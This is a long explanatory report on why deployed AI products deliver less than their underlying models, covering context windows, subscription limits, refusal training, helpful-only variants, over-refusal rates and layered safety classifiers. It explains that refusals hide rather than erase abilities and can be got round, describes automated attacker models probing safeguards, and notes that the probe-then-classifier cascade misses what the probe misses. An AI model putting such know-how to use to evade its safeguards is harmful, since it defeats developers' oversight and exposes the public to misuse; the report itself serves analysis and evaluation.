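A model can accept a long text and still use it poorly. A 2023 Stanford study found early evidence of this in a problem its researchers called "lost in the middle". According to AI Central's *The Context Window*, models were good at recalling information near the beginning and end of a long input, but accuracy could fall by more than 30% when the important part was in the middle.

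MRCR v2, a benchmark that many AI companies report, is harder than the test Google used in 2024. It plants several very similar items in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. Buntz (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% with 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% with 1 million. With eight planted items and 1 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 76%. Each company measured its own models.

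Later models have not always done better. According to the SoylentNews coverage from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, less than half of its predecessor's score. Companies don't all report the test at the same length, so these results may not be exactly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. A customer who moved to the newer Claude model for its other strengths could have got worse recall over long documents.

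As inputs get longer, models may get worse at summarising before they get worse at finding facts. AI Central cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark, which found that most models got worse at summarising once the input passed 32,000 tokens. The models it tested are now old.

More recent models do well with documents of moderate length. Each AA-LCR question requires combining information from several documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. In Subquadratic's comparison, GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81.8% and Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. Haiku and Luna are their companies' small, cheap models, so even these can use far more text than a free plan allows.

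A long context window can be useful even if the model's accuracy at a million tokens is poor. If a user needs one passage from a 1-million-token document, and it is equally likely to be anywhere, an app that keeps only 128,000 tokens has a 12.8% chance of including it. If the model then answers correctly 77% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro did on MRCR at that length, the user gets a right answer about 10% of the time. With the whole document, the same model would be right about 26% of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76%. These estimates are rough, because finding one passage is usually easier than the MRCR task, and good retrieval would do much better than cutting the document.

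### How far compaction makes up the difference

A short context window does not limit requests that fit inside it, as most everyday questions do. A twelve-page window can hold a letter or a news article, but not a thesis, a company's annual report or a software project. The limit therefore mainly affects work such as patent searches, literature reviews and legal checks, and agents that work for hours and build up a long record of their own.

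Agents recover much of what they lose because compaction lets them keep working far beyond the context window, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets and in Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3. However, neither experiment compared working from a summary with working from the full text.

Customers quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* say that summaries lose information. One uses Claude to investigate technical failures and says that with the long window, the model keeps every clue in view from the first alert to the repair. Another raised its agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and none of them gives accuracy figures. The drop in token use is plausible, though, because an agent that has lost a detail often has to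 reopen files it has already read.

Anthropic's Cowork app compacts conversations with Sonnet 5 at 500,000 tokens, although the model has a 1-million-token context window there. The reason could be cost or accuracy, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

Compaction probably makes up for most of the difference for a programming agent, because the code stays on disk and the agent can reread it or rerun the tests. A summary is much less reliable when the work depends on details whose importance becomes clear only later, such as one witness's account of a date in a long set of interviews. Keeping a searchable copy of the original text reduces that risk, as PRO-LONG's log did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the model still has to search for the right thing.

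Free users benefit least from these methods. Compaction can keep a long chat going in a 27,000-token window, but it doesn't let the model compare every chapter of a thesis with all the others. The models behind the free plans could probably do a fair amount of that work, judging by their results on 100,000-token inputs.

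## Defaults, routing and usage limits in subscriptions

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, however much the customer uses it. OpenAI's costs rise with every token, so a flat fee only works if the heaviest users are limited. Companies cap usage, send some questions to cheaper models or shorten the model's thinking, and set modest defaults. As a result, a subscriber can get much less from a model than a developer who pays by the token, even when no safety filter is involved.

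### A month's fee at API prices

Many TerminalBench runs in the UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets used all 10 million of their tokens, so that is a realistic size for a long agent task. GPT-6 Astra might finish the same work with fewer tokens.

The table shows what a task of that size would cost on Astra at OpenAI's API prices, assuming that 90% of the tokens are discounted repeated input and 2% are output.

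| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 9,000,000 | $1.00 | $9 |
| New input, stored for reuse | 800,000 | $12.50 | $10 |
| Output, including thinking | 200,000 | $50.00 | $10 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | $29 |

At these prices, one task costs $29, so $20 covers about two thirds of a task, a $200 fee buys six tasks and a $500 fee buys 17. Every extra 100,000 tokens of output adds $5, and the task would cost $108 if the developer didn't store the input for reuse. OpenAI's half-price Batch and Flex rates would cut the $29 to $14.50. A task a tenth of the size would cost about $2.90, so running one every working day would cost about $60 a month.

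OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its API prices, and light users help pay for heavy users. A plan can therefore include more than its fee would buy through the API, but a company could not offer unlimited long agent runs on its best model for $20.

### What each plan includes

ChatGPT has separate areas for conversation (Chat), longer office tasks (Work) and programming (Codex). Chat's thinking levels rise from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. The Pro level runs on Astra, and the others run on GPT-6 Sol, which costs a fifth as much per token. The table shows the highest level each plan could reach on 21 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI added its newer GPT-6.2 models to Chat. The limits come from OpenAI's help pages, including *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

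| Plan | Highest level in Chat | Astra in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think, on the small model GPT-5.6 Luna | Not included |
| Plus ($20) | High, on GPT-6 Sol | 5–45 messages per five hours, within a weekly limit |
| Pro ($100, $200 or $500) | Pro, on Astra, up to a limit | An allowance with no five-hour limit |
| Business Standard | Pro, on Astra, 15 messages a month | 5–45 messages per five hours |
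| Business Premium | Pro, on Astra, 50 messages a week | An allowance with no five-hour limit |
| Enterprise | Pro, on Astra, if an administrator enables it | Only if an administrator enables it |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that Free and Go accounts would get GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but a later OpenAI help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model.

A Plus subscriber can use Astra to repair a program in Codex but cannot use it in Chat, where they also cannot raise GPT-6 Sol to Extra High. How much capability is withheld from this subscriber therefore depends partly on which part of the app they use.

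The message counts are estimates. Long documents, higher effort and multi-step tasks use up the allowance faster. In five hours, a Plus subscriber can send between 350 and 3,000 messages to GPT-6 Luna, about 70 times as many as to Astra. The subscriber can send only about three times as many messages to GPT-6 Sol as to Astra, although Sol costs a fifth as much per token. Either OpenAI sets a relatively generous allowance for Astra, or Astra needs fewer tokens for the same work.

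Faster modes also use up the allowance more quickly. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Fast mode uses it at 2.5 times the normal rate and Ultrafast at eight times. Among the Pro plans, only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast.

A customer who reaches a limit in Work or Codex can wait, buy credits or, on some plans, pay for an immediate reset. In Chat, the app may switch them to another model. When a customer on the $200 plan reaches the weekly limit for Astra, ChatGPT moves them to the older GPT-5.6 at medium effort, so they lose both the stronger model and the longer thinking. Some could still use the heavier GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which has its own daily allowance, but they must select it themselves.

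In September 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* promised subscribers at least five times the free service's usage per session during peak hours, with a reset every five hours. The company also reserved the right to impose weekly and monthly caps.

Because these allowances have no fixed unit, customers find it hard to tell how much they are getting. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had undercounted most users' consumption of its new GPT-6.2 models. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, the correction meant customers would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra version and 25% faster on Sol. If that means the allowance is used up at 1.4 and 1.25 times the earlier rate, it covers about 29% less work on Astra and 20% less on Sol. OpenAI gave subscribers a one-off reset and did not charge them for the earlier undercounting.

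OpenAI is also merging the allowances for Chat and Work. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026) reports that a small group of Pro subscribers already has the combined system and that OpenAI plans to extend it in December. The company expects most people not to notice a difference, but says some heavy users will reach their limit sooner. Instant conversations will stay unlimited, which gives subscribers a reason to choose Instant even when a question would benefit from more thought.

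### Who chooses how long the model thinks

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, software that decided whether to send a question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Until then, ChatGPT users mostly had to pick a reasoning model themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that month that the share of users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The launch also changed which models people had, so the router may not account for the whole increase. Before the launch, most Plus subscribers were paying for reasoning models that they did not use on a typical day.

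OpenAI has since let users make much of this choice again. In mid-2026, people using GPT-5.5 could turn automatic switching on or off in a menu. By November, Instant no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex questions on Plus and Pro, and OpenAI warned that typing "think harder" would not change the level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes the same change for most large organisations and universities.

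Business accounts can still have ChatGPT add reasoning automatically. This can use up the customer's reasoning allowance while the menu shows Instant, so an employee may run out without ever selecting a higher level.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a slider that is now the usual control for Plus and Pro subscribers. This helps people who know what they want, because the app no longer overrides their choice. But someone who leaves the slider on Instant and asks a difficult tax question gets a quick answer, even though the plan includes longer thinking. Free users can press the Think button, which makes Luna think for longer but does not switch them to a stronger model.

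### Claude Code's reduced default

An episode at Anthropic in spring 2026 showed how much a default matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model, none of which affected the API.

The first change was to reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 had launched in Claude Code with effort set to high, but it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Medium effort also made customers' usage allowances last longer. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

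Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, even though anyone could have fixed the problem with one command. Some may have preferred the faster answers, but others probably never realised that the setting was behind the decline they had noticed. After nearly five weeks, Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April. It set the newer Opus 4.7 to xhigh.

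The second change was meant to save money when a customer returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model still had a record of its actions but not the reasons for them, so it became forgetful and repetitive. ARC Prize's plain scaffold handicapped Sol in much the same way. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. It thinks the bug also caused some customers to run out of their allowance early, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored input cheaply.

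On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

Anthropic says it never deliberately degrades its models, and its account of the bug and the word limit fits that claim. But it lowered the default deliberately, trading some quality for speed. It announced the change inside the program and later called it a mistake.

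Anthropic's staff were slow to notice the problems customers were having, partly because not all employees used the public version of Claude Code. Two internal experiments also made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

### What subscribers use

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what its tools can do and how typical people use them. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, made closing this gap a goal for the year. The overhang is broader than the within-model gap because it includes abilities that customers already have but don't use.

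OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures the overhang by counting the tokens models spend on reasoning. The Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile for reasoning used seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber, and nearly three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber, not counting work done through the API or Codex.

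Apart from OpenAI's staff, these users pay the same fee, so price can't explain the difference between them. Much of it probably comes from the type of question, since a model spends more tokens on harder problems. A person who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners would not get seven times as much value if the model did seven times as much thinking. The figures therefore show how unevenly people use the same plan, not how much better the typical subscriber's answers could have been.

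Figures for business customers are more direct evidence that people neglect features. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis. These are paid accounts, and employers often encourage their use.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing this as a gap that customers should close. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, used the sevenfold figure in an essay about the gap, which Fortune (2026) covered. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the phrase lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks a product most people need every day. He also suggests that advertising could pay for free access to the most expensive models. But if he is right about demand, a better model would not by itself change how most people use ChatGPT.

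### Shortage of computing capacity

Companies often attribute their usage limits to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic said its weekly and monthly caps were meant "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". OpenAI warns Go subscribers of temporary restrictions when demand is high and promises Plus customers priority at busy times.

OpenAI removed the five-hour limits on Work and Codex after it released GPT-5.6, then brought them back for Plus subscribers in August 2026. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that this would help the company manage its resources while keeping weekly usage generous. Five-hour limits suit that purpose because a company needs enough servers for its busiest hour. The limits stop people from using a week's allowance in one afternoon, which can spread out demand without reducing the weekly total.

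A shortage does not explain every limit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price, and attributed the change to its "increasingly efficient models". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* says subscribers objected. On 29 October, OpenAI cancelled the cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowances on its other Pro plans. New servers or cheaper processing could have made these changes possible, but the timing suggests that the planned cut was at least partly a pricing decision.

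Subscribers also do not automatically get the full benefit of cheaper computing. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the API price of its o3 model by 80%, so developers could buy five times as much usage for the same money. BGR's *ChatGPT o3-pro is only available on $200+ plans* (2025) reports that OpenAI doubled the o3 limits for Plus subscribers at the same time.

### Whether the API settles the matter

One can reasonably argue that OpenAI withholds nothing from subscribers, since any developer with a paid API account can run Astra at max effort. The $20 plan includes less computing because it costs less, and the price of more is public. In October, OpenAI began giving some Pro and Business subscribers promotional API credits. The distinction between subscription and API access has almost disappeared for large organisations on token billing, because OpenAI charges them $10 and $50 per million tokens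 for Astra inside ChatGPT, the same as in the API.

Buying credits or using the API works well for a customer who knows what they are missing and can pay for it. A programmer whose Codex allowance runs out halfway through a repair can do either and loses only money. To use the API, somebody who relies on Chat for legal or medical questions would have to set up an account, choose an effort level and rebuild whatever search and file tools they need. The result might still not match Chat exactly. OpenAI says that the GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat is "slightly different" from the version in the API.

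Customers on the cheaper plans also can't buy some options separately. Credits don't unlock Ultrafast on the $100 and $200 plans, and they don't add Astra to a plan that lacks it.

The argument is weakest when customers don't know that anything has changed. The API kept working normally while Claude Code was discarding its reasoning, but users had no reason to switch to the API because for weeks neither they nor Anthropic knew what was wrong. A customer who doesn't know about a default or a routing rule is in much the same position, even if the better setting is free.

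## Refusal training and helpful-only variants

Subscribers who reach their usage limit can wait or buy more, but they cannot pay to unlock a task that the developer has trained the model to decline. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so users cannot turn it off in the settings. To find out what the model could do without this training, a company has to test a separate version, called the helpful-only variant.

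### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, including instructions for a crime. The developer then trains it further to act as an assistant. The simplest way to teach refusals is to collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each and adjust the weights until the model gives those refusals a high probability. Suppose a model would begin 90% of its replies to a request for a phishing email with "Sure". After enough of these examples, it might begin 99% of them with "I can't".

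Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's replies. The training set needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, or the model will learn to refuse because of a single word.

Refusal training does little to change what the model knows about phishing, which it learned along with everything else about email and persuasion. The training therefore tends to hide an ability without erasing it. Anthropic's reviewers saw a small example when they tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The weights were the same with or without that framing, so the ability was there even when the model declined.

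Mythos 5.1 has had refusal training too, although Anthropic describes it as having no safeguards. Anthropic tested it through the API with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without a system prompt or any filters outside the weights. In 94.67% of cases, the reply did not help with the harm. A version without refusal training would presumably help with harmful requests much more often.

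### Helpful-only variants

A developer can make a helpful-only variant by leaving the refusal examples out of the assistant training, or by taking a model that already refuses and training it to comply. Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only" for a version made during training that "does not include any safeguards".

Anthropic does not sell these variants. Its staff use them, as do outside specialists it engages as testers. It gives external evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

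Companies run dangerous-capability tests on helpful-only variants because people can get past refusals and use the model's underlying capabilities, either by finding a wording that works or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. A company that tested only the refusing model could mistake a refusal for a lack of capability.

Refusals had lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in three kinds of biological and chemical weapons testing: expert probing of the model, trials of how much it helps people, and automated tests on known weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of the scores from a helpful-only version. In most of the exercises with people, participants used that version with extended thinking, web search and research tools. Automated tests on novel weapons, which involved tasks such as designing RNA sequences, used the final model.

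Companies also use helpful-only models to test the safeguards on other models, because an attacker that refused to attack would make the protected model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a helpful-only model plays a hacker trying to get forbidden help from a protected model. The attacker may send up to 400 messages, and when the protected model blocks one, it can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

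A helpful-only variant is a close but not exact match for the public model. Anthropic calls the Mythos 5.1 variant representative, but it came from an earlier point in training, so besides refusing less, it lacked some of the final model's later training. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. One likely reason for the refusals is that web text now contains many chatbot refusals, and a model trained on that text can learn to refuse.

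The helpful-only variant may also have been worse in some respects. Reviewers found that it gave optimistic plans until somebody challenged it, made errors of scale, and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the ordinary model too, but said they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. A score from such a variant can therefore underestimate the public model's knowledge, even though the variant refuses less.

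Published results don't always make clear which version of a model was tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had each broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were disabled. If only the outer filters were off, the result came from the weights that customers use and counts toward the within-model gap, but if OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions, it came from sibling models.

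### Scores that refusals pull down

When a model refuses a test question, the scorer normally counts the answer as wrong. If a model refuses a share *r* of the items and solves a share *a* of the rest, its score is

score = (1 − r) × a.

A model that refuses 40% of the test items and solves half of the others scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Dividing by 0.6 gives 50%, but that is the model's real ability only if the refused items are as hard as the ones it attempted. Its ability is 30% if it would have failed all the refused items and 70% if it would have solved them all. Refusals alone can't narrow that range. The items most likely to set off a refusal may be the most technical ones, in which case 50% is too high.

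A small refusal rate can matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as a notable capability, and it reports 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. If refusals had removed 2% of the credit on the first task, the score would have been 0.79.

Counting refusals also misses cases in which a model answers but makes a poor attempt. Only a comparison with a helpful-only variant can reveal these cases, and only if the variant doesn't also make a poor attempt.

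On other work, refusals hide almost none of the model's ability. In one Anthropic test, the model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in a test environment that lacks some of the browser's defences. Mythos 5.1 produced a full attack in 245 of 250 trials, or 98%. Even if all five failures were refusals, the test would have understated the model's ability by only two percentage points. This suggests that the model underlying Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses offensive security work when the task looks like a legitimate test, and that the restrictions on the public version come mostly from the filters around it.

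### Harmless requests wrongly declined

Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Developers call this over-refusal and measure it with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The table shows Anthropic's September 2026 over-refusal results for five models, along with how often each model avoided helping with harmful requests. The claude.ai figures come from tests that included the app's system prompt.

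| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 97.09% | not offered |

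Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests through the API and about one in 290 on claude.ai. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of the five models, about one in 65 on claude.ai. Every prompt in the set touched on a sensitive subject, so the rate across ordinary conversations is probably even lower.

For every model with both figures, over-refusal was higher in the app than through the API because of the app's system prompt. With Fable 5.1, that prompt also cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from 5.33% to 0.47%.

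In the API columns, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests and also handled the smallest share of harmful ones safely, which may reflect a trade-off within the weights. The pattern isn't consistent, since Sonnet 5 refused far more harmless requests than Mythos 5 and was slightly less safe.

These figures understate what users encounter because Anthropic measured them without its production filters, which also block some harmless requests. The test also counts only replies in which the model declined to engage, so it misses cases such as a medical question that gets three cautious sentences when a full answer would have been fine.

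### The safety tax

Teaching a model to refuse might also make it worse at work that has nothing to do with harm, such as mathematics. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid it, gives a clean definition. If θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards and R for performance on reasoning tasks, then

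change = R(θ) − R(θ₀).

When the change is negative, its size is the tax. When it is zero or positive, there is no tax.

*Safety Tax* (2025) brought the idea to reasoning models. Its experiments started with open models that had been trained to reason at length before answering, including a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. That training had made the models less safe. The researchers then trained them on one of two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal consists of blunt refusals, while SafeChain includes reasoning about why a request is or isn't safe.

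Both sets made the models safer but less accurate on three reasoning benchmarks, and DirectRefusal had the larger effect on both safety and accuracy. *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but only for the order of training it studied, in which safety training starts after reasoning training is finished.

That limit matters because a commercial developer can mix harmful requests with mathematics and programming throughout assistant training, so the model never goes through a long final stage of practising only refusals. The damage may come partly from that final stage rather than from safety training itself.

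Studies of possible remedies support the same conclusion. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several. One freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. Others improve the safety examples, for instance by filtering those produced by an existing reasoning model. Another study in the review found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter chains of thought. This is a little surprising, given how badly the blunt refusals in DirectRefusal did. Perhaps a model keeps its habit of reasoning if the safety examples contain a little reasoning, but not if they contain none.

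According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work by Lin and colleagues found that training with human feedback also made ordinary language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training. The survey reports that remedies like this reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. It also defines the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but experiments should determine whether it is inevitable.

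OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found no loss of this kind. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before its training with human feedback and 74.0% after. That training taught the model to be helpful as well as to refuse, so gains from one could have hidden losses from the other. Multiple-choice exams are also less demanding than long chains of reasoning, in which a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error. Still, GPT-4 was an expensively trained commercial product, while the models in *Safety Tax* were open models with a short round of safety training added at the end.

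Anthropic's comments on its helpful-only variant are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that a model without safety training is not simply a more capable one. Refusal training probably removes little general ability from the leading products of 2026. This is uncertain mainly because no company has published scores for a current public model and its helpful-only variant on the same general tests.

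### Partial answers

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This works badly when the same question could come from a defender or an attacker, such as how phishing emails get past spam filters. A full answer may help a criminal, but a refusal fails the office manager who is trying to protect her staff.

OpenAI described another approach for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then judges its answer and not the apparent intent behind the question. An unsafe answer loses reward in proportion to how serious the harm would be, and a helpful one gains reward, whether it does the task directly or helps in some other way, for instance by pointing to a safe alternative. One simple reward with these properties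 is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scored from 0 to 1. A complete phishing email might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which makes 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe and useless, so it also earns 0. An explanation of the tricks that such emails use and the filter settings that catch them might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63. Under this reward, the model has no reason to prefer a flat refusal when it could safely say something useful.

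OpenAI compared models trained in this way with refusal-trained ones in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. It reports safer answers to ambiguous requests, less severe harm when an answer was unsafe, and a substantial gain in helpfulness. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

For users, partial answers should reduce both the work a model turns down and the harmless requests it wrongly refuses. They also make lost ability harder to measure. A tester can count refusals and roughly correct for them with the formula above. But if the model gives a sound general explanation and leaves out the decisive step, the scorer marks the answer wrong, and the model appears less capable than it is.

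Graders also disagree about where a partial answer becomes a harmful one. When users asked about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the exact request but then gave related practical details. In one case, it refused to name an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such replies as failures, even though they often discouraged drug use. Illegal drugs accounted for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the table. A reward that credited harm reduction might have favoured some of the same replies.

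Some researchers try to get fuller answers from a model without retraining it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) shifts the model's internal signals while it runs, so that it still refuses the harmful part of a request but explains why and offers an alternative.

### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and whose weights it published in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training.

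Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it without the company's filters. Retraining it to stop refusing is usually cheap, because the model can already do what it was trained to refuse. The Indian Express points out that the developer also has less power to monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that some of the skill came from security material in the general training data and some from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

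Moonshot also tested a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the filtering, to measure the filtering's effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

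| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. General programming skill probably explains most of the remaining gain, since somebody who can find and fix bugs in an operating system already knows much of what an attacker needs.

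The loss looks somewhat larger for a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, three-attempt scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would mean success rates of about 54% and 42% per attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough. In any case, a determined attacker can make more than three attempts.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless. Moonshot reports that the filtered model scores below DeepSeek's open model and that the unfiltered one would have scored above it. It also says the released model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

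All four scores come from Moonshot's own internal test, and The Indian Express noted at the launch that nobody had verified the results independently. The British and American government institutes did examine the predecessor, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent leading models at cyber tasks. That is consistent with its low score in Moonshot's table, but the assessment didn't test the effect of the filtering. Maier's account also doesn't compare scores for ordinary programming with and without the filtering, so it is unclear whether the missing data made the model worse at harmless work.

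The 9.5 points are not part of the within-model gap, because the stronger version has different weights. Rewording a request will not recover the missing skill. Outsiders who have the weights could try to restore it by training the model on their own security data, but most of them have far too little computing power to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters further.

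## Safety classifiers, fallback models and vetted access

Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic left the skill in the weights that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share, and uses safety classifiers to keep most customers from using it. Because Fable and Mythos differ only in those safeguards, comparing them gives the cleanest measurement available of the capability gap between products built on the same model. The gap is close to zero on ordinary programming, about 5 points on command-line work and about 90 points on building attacks against a web browser.

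### How the classifiers work

Anthropic screens Fable's traffic for hacking in two stages, starting with a probe. As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode what the model has made of the text so far. A probe is a small formula that reads some of them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h values are activations, and the developer has already fitted the w values and b to examples of hacking and of ordinary conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a language model trained as a classifier. The system combines this classifier's verdict with the probe's to decide whether to block.

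Putting the probe first saves computing. The main model has to calculate its activations anyway, so a probe costs very little, while the classifier has to process the text from scratch. The extra cost is roughly

extra cost = probe + e × classifier,

where e is the share of traffic that the probe passes on. Suppose the classifier costs a fifth as much to run as Fable, and the probe passes on 10% of traffic. The extra cost is then about 2% of Fable's own, compared with 20% if the classifier read everything. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The drawback is that the classifier never sees a harmful conversation that the probe misses.

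Anthropic trained its hacking classifiers on harmful exchanges and on variations that imitated attempts to get past the classifiers, including many that its own automated attackers had generated. It gave extra weight to long agent sessions because they make large-scale abuse possible.

The classifiers also need a rule about what to block, and security work is rarely clearly good or bad. Anthropic treats patching a known flaw or responding to a break-in as benign. It always prohibits some uses, and it blocks a "high-risk dual-use" group for the general public but allows it for some users. Since version 5.1, all Fable customers have been able to look for flaws in a program's source code. The public still can't use it to look for flaws in a compiled program, the finished file that a computer runs, because attackers more often have to work without the source.

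Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, requests for help building frontier AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor.

What happens to a blocked request depends on the product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its apps passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user which model had answered. The main API returned only a code for the type of refusal by default. Developers could switch on the fallback or write their own.

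### Scores on identical weights

Anthropic has published several pairs of scores for the same weights with and without Fable's safeguards. The Mythos column in the table gives the scores from the less restricted configuration.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 5 | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
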